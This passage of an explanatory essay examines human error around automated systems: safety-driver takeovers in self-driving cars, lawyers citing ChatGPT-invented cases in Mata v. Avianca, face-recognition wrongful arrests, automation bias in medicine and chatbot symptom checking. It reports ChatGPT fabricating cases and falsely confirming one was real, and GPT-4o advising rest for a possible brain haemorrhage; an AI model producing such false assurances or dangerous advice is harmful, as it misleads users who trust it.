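Judging the 2018 crash depends less on such guesses. The motorcyclist was in the right-hand lane, and the software would have kept the van in the middle one, so the van would very probably have missed the motorcycle. The replay still had to correctly model the merging car on the left and any traffic behind the van as it slowed. Waymo's claim is plausible, but less certain than the company suggested.

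### Who can check the replay?

Waymo ran the 2018 replay on its own software and announced the result after its van had injured someone, so it had an interest in the answer. To check the result, an outsider would need the van's logs, the software version and the assumptions about other road users. Waymo's public statement contains only the result. Schwall and colleagues describe Waymo's models of human reactions as proprietary.

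The result could still be true. Waymo has also published replays that reflect badly on its software. Schwall and colleagues list 27 occasions, all in 2019, when the car would have touched something or someone if the safety driver had not taken over. In four of them, another driver tried to pass on the right as the car was about to turn right, and in the replay the car turned and the two vehicles collided. In two real collisions that followed a takeover, the replays indicated that the impact would have been somewhat worse without it.

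Those results are more convincing than the 2018 one because the company had less to gain from them. When the company's replay of a single crash clears its own software, an independent investigator should be able to rerun the replay with different assumptions. If the car avoids the crash under every reasonable assumption, it matters much less who ran the simulation.

### What could the driver have known?

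Waymo said its software was tracking every object around the van and had correctly predicted what the merging car and the motorcyclist would do. The driver was watching the car ahead and could not see those predictions. Waymo wrote that people often have to make "split second decisions with insufficient context".

The replay therefore compares the driver with a machine that had much more information. It would be fairer to compare him with another competent driver in the same seat, but that requires another simulation that models such a driver.

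A United Nations regulation contains two such models for judging whether a human could have prevented a crash. Solin (2025), in *Assessing the crash avoidance potential of cut-in crashes*, tested both on reconstructions of real crashes in which one car changed lanes into another's path. In the 13 crashes where the car changing lanes started fully ahead and the following car hit it with its front, one model avoided 5, or 38%. The other avoided 9 of 11, or 82%, after Solin excluded two cases in which it braked too early to be reacting to the lane change. The samples are small, but the two models clearly gave different results for some crashes.

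Solin's thesis also shows how hindsight affects such judgements. To find the maximum number of crashes that braking could prevent, he marked when each lane change began, already knowing that it would end in a crash. He chose the earliest moment he could identify, even when the movement was still too slight for anyone to be sure what it meant. In one case, detecting the lane change 0.19 seconds later turned an avoided crash into a collision. Anyone who reviews a video of a takeover has the same benefit of hindsight, which the driver did not have.

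A fair review would consider only what the driver could see and how much time the driver had. It would also judge the takeover separately from the movement that followed, since in Mountain View the lane change caused the harm. The same move would have been just as risky if the right-hand lane had been empty, but nobody would have reviewed it.

### The crashes that overrides prevent

Collision reports include overrides that caused a crash but not those that prevented one. This selection effect makes overrides look worse than they are.

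Suppose, using invented numbers, that safety drivers take over in all of 1,000 alarming moments. Under the software alone, the cars would have crashed 20 times. With the overrides they crash 5 times, and the software would have avoided 4 of those crashes.

| | No crash after the override | Crash after the override |
|---|---|---|
| **Software alone would not have crashed** | 976 | 4 |
| **Software alone would have crashed** | 19 | 1 |

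The drivers' overrides prevented 19 crashes and caused 4, reducing the total from 20 to 5. But collision reports cover only the 5 crashes that happened, and 4 of those look like driver error. If the company reacted by forbidding overrides, it would have four times as many crashes.

The example also helps in judging individual drivers. If all 1,000 moments looked alike from the driver's seat, the 4 drivers who caused crashes made the same decision as the 19 who prevented them. Taking over was a good decision because it cut the risk of a crash from 2% to 0.5%. But if all 4 changed lanes without looking, they made an avoidable error, and the company could train its drivers to look first without discouraging takeovers.

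Most published figures on takeovers and crashes come from the right-hand column. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, studied 168 crashes in California between 2015 and 2019 in which the car had been driving itself until the crash or until a disengagement shortly before it. There were disengagements in 41 of them, and the researchers sorted these by cause, using the companies' own descriptions:

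| Cause of the disengagement | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Precaution by the safety driver | 19 |
| Reckless behaviour by another road user | 16 |
| Unwanted movement by the car | 3 |
| Planned test | 2 |
| Error by the safety driver | 1 |

These are reasons for switching to manual driving, not causes of the crashes. Only one case is labeled "error", but other drivers may also have made mistakes, since a driver could take over for a good reason and then steer badly. A takeover labeled "precaution" may still have been necessary.

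Song and colleagues also found that a collision followed 68% of these disengagements with no other action in between. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, wrongly cite this as evidence that 68% of disengagements happened in situations that would have led to an imminent collision without the takeover. All 41 disengagements in the sample ended in a collision despite the takeover, and the sample includes none that ended safely. An earlier study cited by Song and colleagues compared crashes with all reported disengagements in California and found that about 1 disengagement in 178 led to a crash.

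Chen and Shladover counted 145 crashes in San Francisco between December 2019 and November 2022 in which the car was driving itself or had been until just before the crash. Of these, 26 came just after a disengagement, and they suggest attributing all 26 to the automation because it had been driving until moments earlier. But without a replay, there is no more reason to blame the software for all of them than to blame the drivers. Chen and Shladover also point out that their data would not include takeovers that prevented crashes.

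Companies can estimate what would have happened without an override by replaying every takeover. Government Technology reported that Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, counted eight occasions in the last three months of 2014 when its car would have crashed without the test driver, and five in all of 2015. The rate fell from one every 6,250 miles to one every 74,000.

The later figures from Schwall and colleagues cover 6.1 million miles around Phoenix. The cars had 20 real contacts, some of them very minor, and Waymo estimated from replays that its safety drivers prevented another 27 by taking over.

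The replays showed no contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. Those takeovers weren't necessarily mistakes, because most had nothing to do with safety and an unnecessary takeover usually does no harm.

Outsiders will soon know less about harmless takeovers in California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has published disengagement reports every year, most recently for the 12 months to November 2025, when companies drove more than 9 million test miles. In April 2026, it adopted new rules that replace these reports. The DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies will now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably, so precautionary takeovers will no longer be reported.

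The department has a point, since a bare count of takeovers doesn't show which ones prevented a crash, and Chen and Shladover complain that the old requirement was too vague for companies to report consistently. But without reports of precautionary takeovers, the public record will contain mostly the overrides that went wrong. Some of the others may appear in a proposed new category for hard braking. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) defines this as braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second that slows the car by at least 3 m/s, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. A takeover with gentler braking would not qualify, even if it prevented a crash.

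### When the driver should have taken over

A driver can also make the opposite mistake and leave the software on when it is wrong. Google's test driver did this in Mountain View on 14 February 2016. The car had pulled to the right of a queue at a traffic light to turn right, but sandbags blocked its way. As the light turned green, it started to move back towards the middle of the lane. The driver expected a bus to yield and did not intervene. The car hit the bus, but nobody was hurt.

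Google accepted "some responsibility" because the collision would not have happened if its car had not moved. The company then changed the software to treat buses and other heavy vehicles as less likely to yield.

The driver's failure to take over in this crash was over-reliance, because braking would probably have let the bus pass and avoided the collision. Whether he decided badly depends on how likely the bus was to yield, judging by what he could see. He did have a reason for extra caution, because Google's cars had begun to move away from the middle of the lane only a few weeks earlier, so the manoeuvre was new.

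If the driver had braked, the bus would have gone past and there would have been no crash. But if he had braked and been hit from behind, the same critic could have blamed him for taking over. Judging drivers only by outcomes makes them wrong whenever there is a crash, whether or not they took over.

### How the balance shifts as software improves

In the invented example, the drivers prevented 19 of the 20 crashes the software would have had and caused 4 new ones. If they keep the same habits, overriding helps only while the software alone would crash more than about 4 times in 1,000 alarming moments.

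Suppose a new version of the software would crash only twice if drivers left it alone. The drivers prevent nearly all of those crashes but still cause about 4, so overriding now doubles the number of crashes. In the collision reports, the share that looks like driver error rises from 80% to about 98%. Both percentages make the drivers look bad, but overriding prevented a net 15 crashes with the old software and adds about 2 with the new. The share of crashes that look like driver error is therefore little help in deciding whether drivers should override less. That decision requires an estimate of how often the software would crash without overrides.

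Recent evidence shows that some self-driving cars crash much less often than people do. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. The researchers read the crash narratives and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than the human rate. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

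The study's results make it more likely that overriding a current Waymo car would do harm, but they don't prove it. The study compares driverless cars with ordinary drivers, not with safety drivers who step in occasionally. It also averages over all driving, most of which is uneventful, whereas overrides happen in alarming moments, when the software may perform worst.

The results also apply only to driverless operation. Companies remove the safety driver once they trust the software, so people who can override the software are often in less proven cars. California's new rules require at least 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before a company can start driverless testing of light vehicles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

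Crash rates have differed widely even among driverless systems. In early San Francisco data from 2022 and 2023, Chen and Shladover found 14 crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and 59 for Cruise's in its pilot programme. The rate for Uber's human drivers in 2020 was about 16. The driverless samples were small, with 14 crashes for Waymo and 27 for Cruise, and Uber drivers may not have reported every minor crash. Still, a safety driver who moved between Waymo and Cruise might have needed to change how readily they took over.

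## Misreading what an AI system says

People misread chatbot answers and lists of face matches even though the output is on a screen and they usually have time to think about it. A safety driver, by contrast, can't see the software's plan and may have only a second to act.

### Four ways to misread an output

Suppose someone photographs a wild mushroom and asks an app what it is. They could misread the answer in four ways:

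- The app names an edible species, but the mushroom is a death cap. A person who believes the app takes a false statement as true.
- The app gives an edible species a score of 87%. A person who treats the matter as settled takes a score for a verdict. Even if 87% is an accurate probability, the other 13% may include something deadly.
- The app adds three paragraphs about gills and spores. A person who feels surer because the answer is so thorough takes long, fluent text for confidence, although the app might write three paragraphs about a guess.
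- The app correctly names an edible species. A person who concludes that this mushroom is safe to eat takes an answer to one question for an answer to another, because the mushroom may have gone bad.

A person can misread an app's output and end up in hospital even when the app gives an accurate figure, such as 87%, or identifies the right species. These are user errors, but they don't count as over-reliance, because over-reliance requires the system to be wrong.

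### A lawyer takes ChatGPT for a search engine

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, an air travel treaty. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing it. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes how Schwartz looked for them.

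Schwartz had about 30 years' experience, all of it in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family but had never used it. He assumed it was "like a super search engine". A search engine finds existing documents, whereas a language model composes new text, which can include invented court decisions.

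Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled", meaning paused, by the bankruptcy. He then asked for supporting cases, and later for more, and ChatGPT made them up. Schwartz believed the cases were real. He also treated the reply as research into what the law was, although he had asked for an argument for his client's side.

Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March. LoDuca testified that he had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years.

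Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of the cases. The court couldn't find several of them either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. In late April he submitted excerpts that Schwartz had compiled. One of them, *Varghese*, began as a claim over the death of George Varghese and turned into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight, and another cited itself as a precedent.

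Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it. He told the court he had assumed it was unpublished or under appeal: "I just never thought it could be made up." At some point he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that it was in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. Schwartz's accounts of when and why he asked contradicted each other.

Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool". But the federal rules require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before presenting a legal argument to a court, which gives them a "gatekeeping role". He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith by consciously avoiding the truth and making false statements. He wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had come clean soon after Avianca's brief or his April orders. Charlotin's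 *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake decision.

The affair began as a careless user error and became deception when the lawyers kept defending the cases despite having good reason to know they were fake. That change may have come before Avianca's reply, because Castel noted that Schwartz's testimony could mean he had already failed to find *Varghese* before the brief was filed.

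### How many such cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, with a few exceptions at his discretion. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

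New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter after almost eight weeks. At that pace the quarter's total would be about 200, although late additions could raise it.

Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, lawyers may be reading AI output no more carefully than before but encountering fewer false statements. The database can't show whether this is true, because it contains only the errors that courts noticed. A judge can discover an invented case by looking it up, but someone has to read a real case to discover that a brief misdescribes it. By Charlotin's count, the *Mata* brief misrepresented seven decisions and invented others.

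Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. But professionals still make the same mistake more than three years after *Mata*. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for citing four invented cases, among other violations. A federal court had ordered her to produce the four cases, and she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not contain them, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

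In England, a senior prosecutor's written decision to continue a prosecution cited a nonexistent case, *R v J*, three times. Rose (2026) reported in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the prosecutor said she had meant a 2009 decision with a similar name, and that the High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a passage saying the Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. The judges held that the error made no difference to the outcome, so the harm was mostly wasted time.

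Courts have not relaxed the standard for people who use AI. In *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), a US federal court held that a lawyer must make sure cited authorities are trustworthy "regardless of whether a lawyer uses AI or not".

### How many innocent people a face search finds

Face-recognition software reduces each photograph to a set of numbers, scores how similar two sets are, and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. Its false-match rate is the share of comparisons between photographs of two different people that it reports as matches. The figures below are assumptions to illustrate the arithmetic.

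Suppose the false-match rate is 1 in 100,000. At a passport gate, where the software compares each traveller with one passport photo, only one impostor in 100,000 would get through. But a detective who searches a gallery of 10 million photographs makes 10 million comparisons, so the expected number of false matches is:

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100

If the culprit's photograph is in the gallery and the software finds it 90% of the time, an average search gives 0.9 correct matches and 100 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the matches are the culprit. A detective who hears "wrong once in 100,000" and thinks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the suspect is innocent has confused the software's error rate with the probability of innocence.

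A lower false-match rate helps, but even a very low one leaves a lot of doubt:

| False-match rate | Expected false matches in 10 million photos | Share of matches that are the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 47% |

These shares are generous, because a stricter threshold would also make the software miss the culprit more often, and every match is false if the culprit isn't in the gallery. Software that shows only the best five candidates hides the problem, because the detective doesn't learn how many other faces passed the threshold. The top candidate is more likely to be right than an average match, but may still be only the closest lookalike in the gallery.

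Independent evidence improves the odds quickly. Suppose the detective checks whether each match was near the crime scene that day, and only 1 innocent person in 1,000 would have been. At the 1 in 100,000 rate, the expected number of innocent matches who pass both tests drops from 100 to 0.1, compared with 0.9 for the culprit, so someone who passes both is the culprit about 90% of the time.

A witness who identifies the suspect from a photograph adds much less. The software selected people who look like the culprit, so a witness could easily confuse them too.

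### The arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio

In 2024 police arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face-recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. He is now suing a police detective from Florence, Kentucky, for false arrest and malicious prosecution, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

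Osorio's complaint accuses the detective of relying on the match without properly verifying who he was. It also says the department's own policy treats matches only as leads, not as proof of identity.

On 6 November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI that the individual in question has committed a crime". For now, he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from many lawsuits over their work. At this stage a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct would be unlawful if it happened, so the ruling does not establish that the detective did what Osorio alleges.

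If the claims are true, the detective may have made a user error by believing that the match proved who the suspect was. If he knew that the policy required further steps and skipped them to save time, he committed a violation.

The judge's wording overstates what the software does. Face-recognition software finds photographs that look like a given face, but it doesn't determine who committed a crime. An officer who makes an arrest on a match alone has assumed that the resemblance establishes who passed the cheque.

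Another facial recognition match led to a longer detention. In July 2025, US marshals in Tennessee arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps at gunpoint while she was looking after four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. She is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota used the match as grounds for arrest without any corroborating evidence, according to McConvey (2026) in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That count includes only the cases that came to light, and calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches police ran.

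### Long answers and overconfident readers

When a language model answers a question, it also computes a probability for its answer. Developers can read that probability, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measures how much information users lose as a result.

In the study, 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and, in most cases, its explanation. They estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old.

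The score for these estimates is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than guessing.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [B]", a negligible difference.

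Participants responded sensibly to expressions of doubt. When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants' estimates were noticeably better, but their own answers to the questions were not. Most knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a good one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

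The experiment was harder than ordinary use. The researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Current models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, and people at home can look things up. It's not clear whether people at home are any better at using the text alone to spot the remaining mistakes.

### How automation bias works

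Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. The bias does no harm while the system is right. A doctor who accepts a diagnosis without checking it shows the same habit whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, but this counts as over-reliance only when the diagnosis is wrong.

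*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that the bias produces. In a commission error, the user follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as Schwartz did when he failed to find *Varghese* and cited it anyway. In an omission error, the user fails to act because the system did not prompt them to, as when a nurse misses a deteriorating patient because no alarm sounded.

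In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed the bias to how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Attention is limited, and checking a system that is usually right seldom turns up an error. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and each check takes 10 minutes. A user who checks everything spends an average of 200 minutes per error found. If the system improves to 99%, that rises to 1,000 minutes. A user who has stopped checking sees almost no bad results, so they have little reason to start again.

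People also defer more to a system as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. Fluent text might also strengthen the bias by making an answer sound more certain than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. The effect of length that Steyvers and colleagues found is consistent with this idea.

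### Doctors who see wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced one of the largest effects on record. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

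When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they got most of these cases wrong. The experiment shows that a run of good advice can lead radiologists to follow bad advice. It doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals, because a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases might soon lose its users' trust.

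In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with an answer from CORA, a working language model that cites medical sources. Before answering again, they judged whether each source supported CORA's answer.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. (Everyone answered alone first, so a second look at the question may explain some of the improvement.)

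In 48 decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and CORA was wrong. Doctors gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported CORA, and in 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

Doctors had good reason to pay attention to the sources, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of them saw a supporting source and on 65.8% of the rest. But a source can support a wrong answer, and some doctors seem to have assumed that a supported answer was correct. Doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may also have been quicker to see support for it. The researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random, so they can't rule this out.

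The doctors made more errors by ignoring good advice. In 171 decisions they started out wrong while CORA was right, and in 61 of these they stayed wrong. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the doctors would have done better by copying it every time. The used-car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' study also ignored good advice. A hospital that responded to the 15 bad reversals by telling doctors to distrust the system could easily increase the total number of errors.

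In a randomised trial, pathologists examined lung tissue with and without the help of an AI model. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy got worse with the AI in only 32 observations, or 0.6%. In 12 of these, the pathologist had adopted the AI's wrong prediction.

That figure is low in large part because the AI was usually right. It was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, so even pathologists who accepted every prediction would have adopted a wrong one in at most 2.3% of observations. The 12 harmful adoptions were 10% of the wrong predictions, which suggests that the pathologists were paying attention. They could see the tissue themselves and compare it with the AI's answer.

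Explaining the AI's reasoning to users may not help. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss.

### Is a false output the system's fault?

ChatGPT made up the cases, gave them judges and docket numbers, and produced a false assurance when Schwartz asked whether one was real. It seems unfair to call the result user error when the system generated every false sentence.

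The system and the lawyers both failed, and neither failure excuses the other. The system produced false output, which did no harm while it was only on Schwartz's screen. It reached the court because he put it in a brief and LoDuca signed the brief without looking up any of the cases.

The objection is more persuasive about what a user could have noticed. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues could barely tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them, so it makes little sense to blame a layperson for missing an error in fluent text. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better, but the ordinary explanations did not include that information. When a developer could have included a signal of doubt in a product but didn't, the user's misplaced confidence is partly a design-induced error.

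Developers can't remove the problem just by making a model withhold its doubtful answers. Its internal probabilities are informative but far from perfect, so it would also withhold many good answers. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model that is wrong 25% of the time has to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5%. It would then answer fewer than 40 of every 100 questions. Many users would reasonably prefer the original model, despite its higher error rate, provided they could check its answers.

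How much the user is to blame therefore depends largely on whether checking was feasible. It was feasible for Schwartz, who testified that he knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the decision, and who had weeks to do so. When he did look for *Varghese*, he could not find it, and he disregarded that result. Asking ChatGPT whether the case was real was not a check, because the answer came from the same system that had made the case up.

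The English prosecutor may not have meant to use AI, if the reference came from a search page. But she was citing a precedent in a decision about a criminal prosecution, and anyone doing that should open the law report, whatever the source of the reference.

People without a lawyer can also use free tools, including those Hicks describes, which compare AI's legal work with real court records. But they may not know they need to if they have never heard of invented citations, and it can take legal training to notice when a chatbot misdescribes a real case. They therefore deserve less blame than Schwartz for the same mistake.

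The evidence that cleared Osorio showed where he was at a particular time. An investigator could have asked about that before the arrest, and nothing in the published account suggests an emergency.

Checking was much harder for the doctors in the two experiments. A radiologist reading a mammogram cannot look up the right answer in a database and must rely on the same judgement that the suggestion has just influenced. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study did check the sources, and in 15 cases the check seems to have made things worse.

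Sometimes the deployer makes proper checking impossible, for example by requiring an insurance clerk to approve several hundred automated decisions a day. At 300 in an eight-hour day, the clerk has 96 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 10 minutes, checking them all would take 50 hours. A clerk who approves a wrong decision has still made an error, but whoever set the quota had already decided that most decisions would go unchecked.

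## Giving an AI system the wrong input or using the wrong mode

A person who gives an AI system the wrong facts can come to harm even if they understand its answer. In an input error, the user leaves out information, gives wrong or unsuitable information, or uses the system outside the conditions its developers built it for.

Suppose a dosing app recommends 15 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight. A child weighs 20 kg, or 44 pounds, and a nurse types 44 into a box that expects kilograms. The app multiplies correctly and recommends 660 mg instead of 300 mg. The nurse could enter the right weight and still get a harmful answer if the formula is valid only for adults.

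Mode confusion is a false belief about what state an automated system is in or what it will do next. A driver on a motorway might tap the brake, which switches off the steering assistance, and then relax their grip on the wheel because they think the assistance is still on. The car drifts out of its lane even though every part of it has worked as designed. An accelerator that overrides only part of the automation, as in the Texas crash, can cause the same confusion.

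Giving a system the wrong input and using it in the wrong mode can look alike to an observer. An engineer who deletes a live database, thinking it is the test copy, may have typed the command they intended but been mistaken about which system would receive it.

### Members of the public ask chatbots for a diagnosis

Researchers at the University of Oxford tested how well people without medical training could use language models to judge medical problems. They posted the trial in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios for the trial, including one about a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out and another about a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*).

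The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, had to work out what the illness might be and what to do about it, for example whether to stay at home, see a GP or call an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The results below come from Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) and heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

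| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

People with a chatbot recognised the illness less often than people without one, and they were no better at choosing what to do.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect replies. One participant reported severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and the model suggested indigestion. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, the participant had left out details of the pain's severity, location and frequency that would probably have pointed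 to gallstones. About half of the mistakes appeared to be user error of this kind, according to the article. If that estimate comes from the 30 conversations, it is based on at most 15 of them.

Incomplete input explains only part of the gap, however. The models named at least one correct condition in 65% to 73% of the conversations, heise online reports. That is roughly 22 to 30 percentage points below their rate with the full scenario. The rate for participants' final answers was another 30 to 39 points lower, so more of the loss came after the right condition was already on the screen.

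This calculation is rough, since the three models had different results and some participants may have known the answer without help. But it doesn't fit well with the explanation in *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which attributes the fall in accuracy largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from nonexperts.

Participants who passed over a correct condition were under-relying on the model, but not always out of stubbornness. Bean and colleagues found that the replies often mixed good and bad suggestions, which users struggled to tell apart. If a reply lists indigestion, an ulcer and gallstones as possible causes and one of them is correct, the user still doesn't know which one.

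### One word about a headache

Two participants had the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the space around the brain. Both told GPT-4o that they had a headache and a stiff neck and that light bothered them. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model told them to seek emergency care. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and the model said they might have a migraine or tension headache and suggested rest in a dark, quiet room. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* notes that the advice to rest could kill the patient.

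The second participant made an input error by leaving out that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important clue. This is an easy mistake, because a layperson has no particular reason to think that how quickly a headache starts matters more than how much it hurts.

The model's reply was still poor given the information the participant provided. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can indicate meningitis, and GPT-4o's reply to the other participant mentioned that possibility. A doctor who heard those three symptoms would have asked when the headache started.

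Doctors don't expect patients to know what is relevant. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between what patients first type and what a model needs the "preformulation gap", and notes that closing it has long been the doctor's job. The paper cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted.

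Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author, agrees. He told The New York Times that users should not necessarily bear the burden of writing the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do.

Breda and colleagues at Google tested whether that helps. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app in the United States described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a Gemini-based chatbot, assigned at random. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four drew out more information, either with the standard questions doctors learn or with questions the model chose. The researchers then checked whether the chatbot's five suggested diagnoses included the one the participant reported getting from a healthcare provider.

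The four chatbot versions that asked users for more information averaged 27.6% higher accuracy than the one that let users lead the conversation. Standard questions led to a correct suggestion 78% of the time and the model's own questions 72%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some may have reported it wrongly. Still, participants were similar in every group, so the better results came from the chatbot's design and not from more careful users.

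When a chatbot could have asked for a missing fact and didn't, the user's omission is partly a design-induced error. Users don't seem to resent being asked. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared a chatbot that sought context with the ordinary model it was built on, and preferred the one that asked. But asking more questions addresses only the first part of the loss in the Oxford trial, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list and did not score what users concluded from it.

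### How far the trial applies to real patients

Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise online that the models' 94.9% score was "somewhat misleading" because people with expertise had probably written the queries. She has a point, since almost no patient could summarize a case as completely as a doctor. The score is better read as an upper limit than as the accuracy a careful user could expect.

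The trial may understate the problem, because its participants had such a summary to work from and real patients do not. But the participants were describing made-up illnesses, as Ethan Goh of Stanford University told The New York Times. A person with real stomach pain knows where it hurts and has a strong reason to keep asking.

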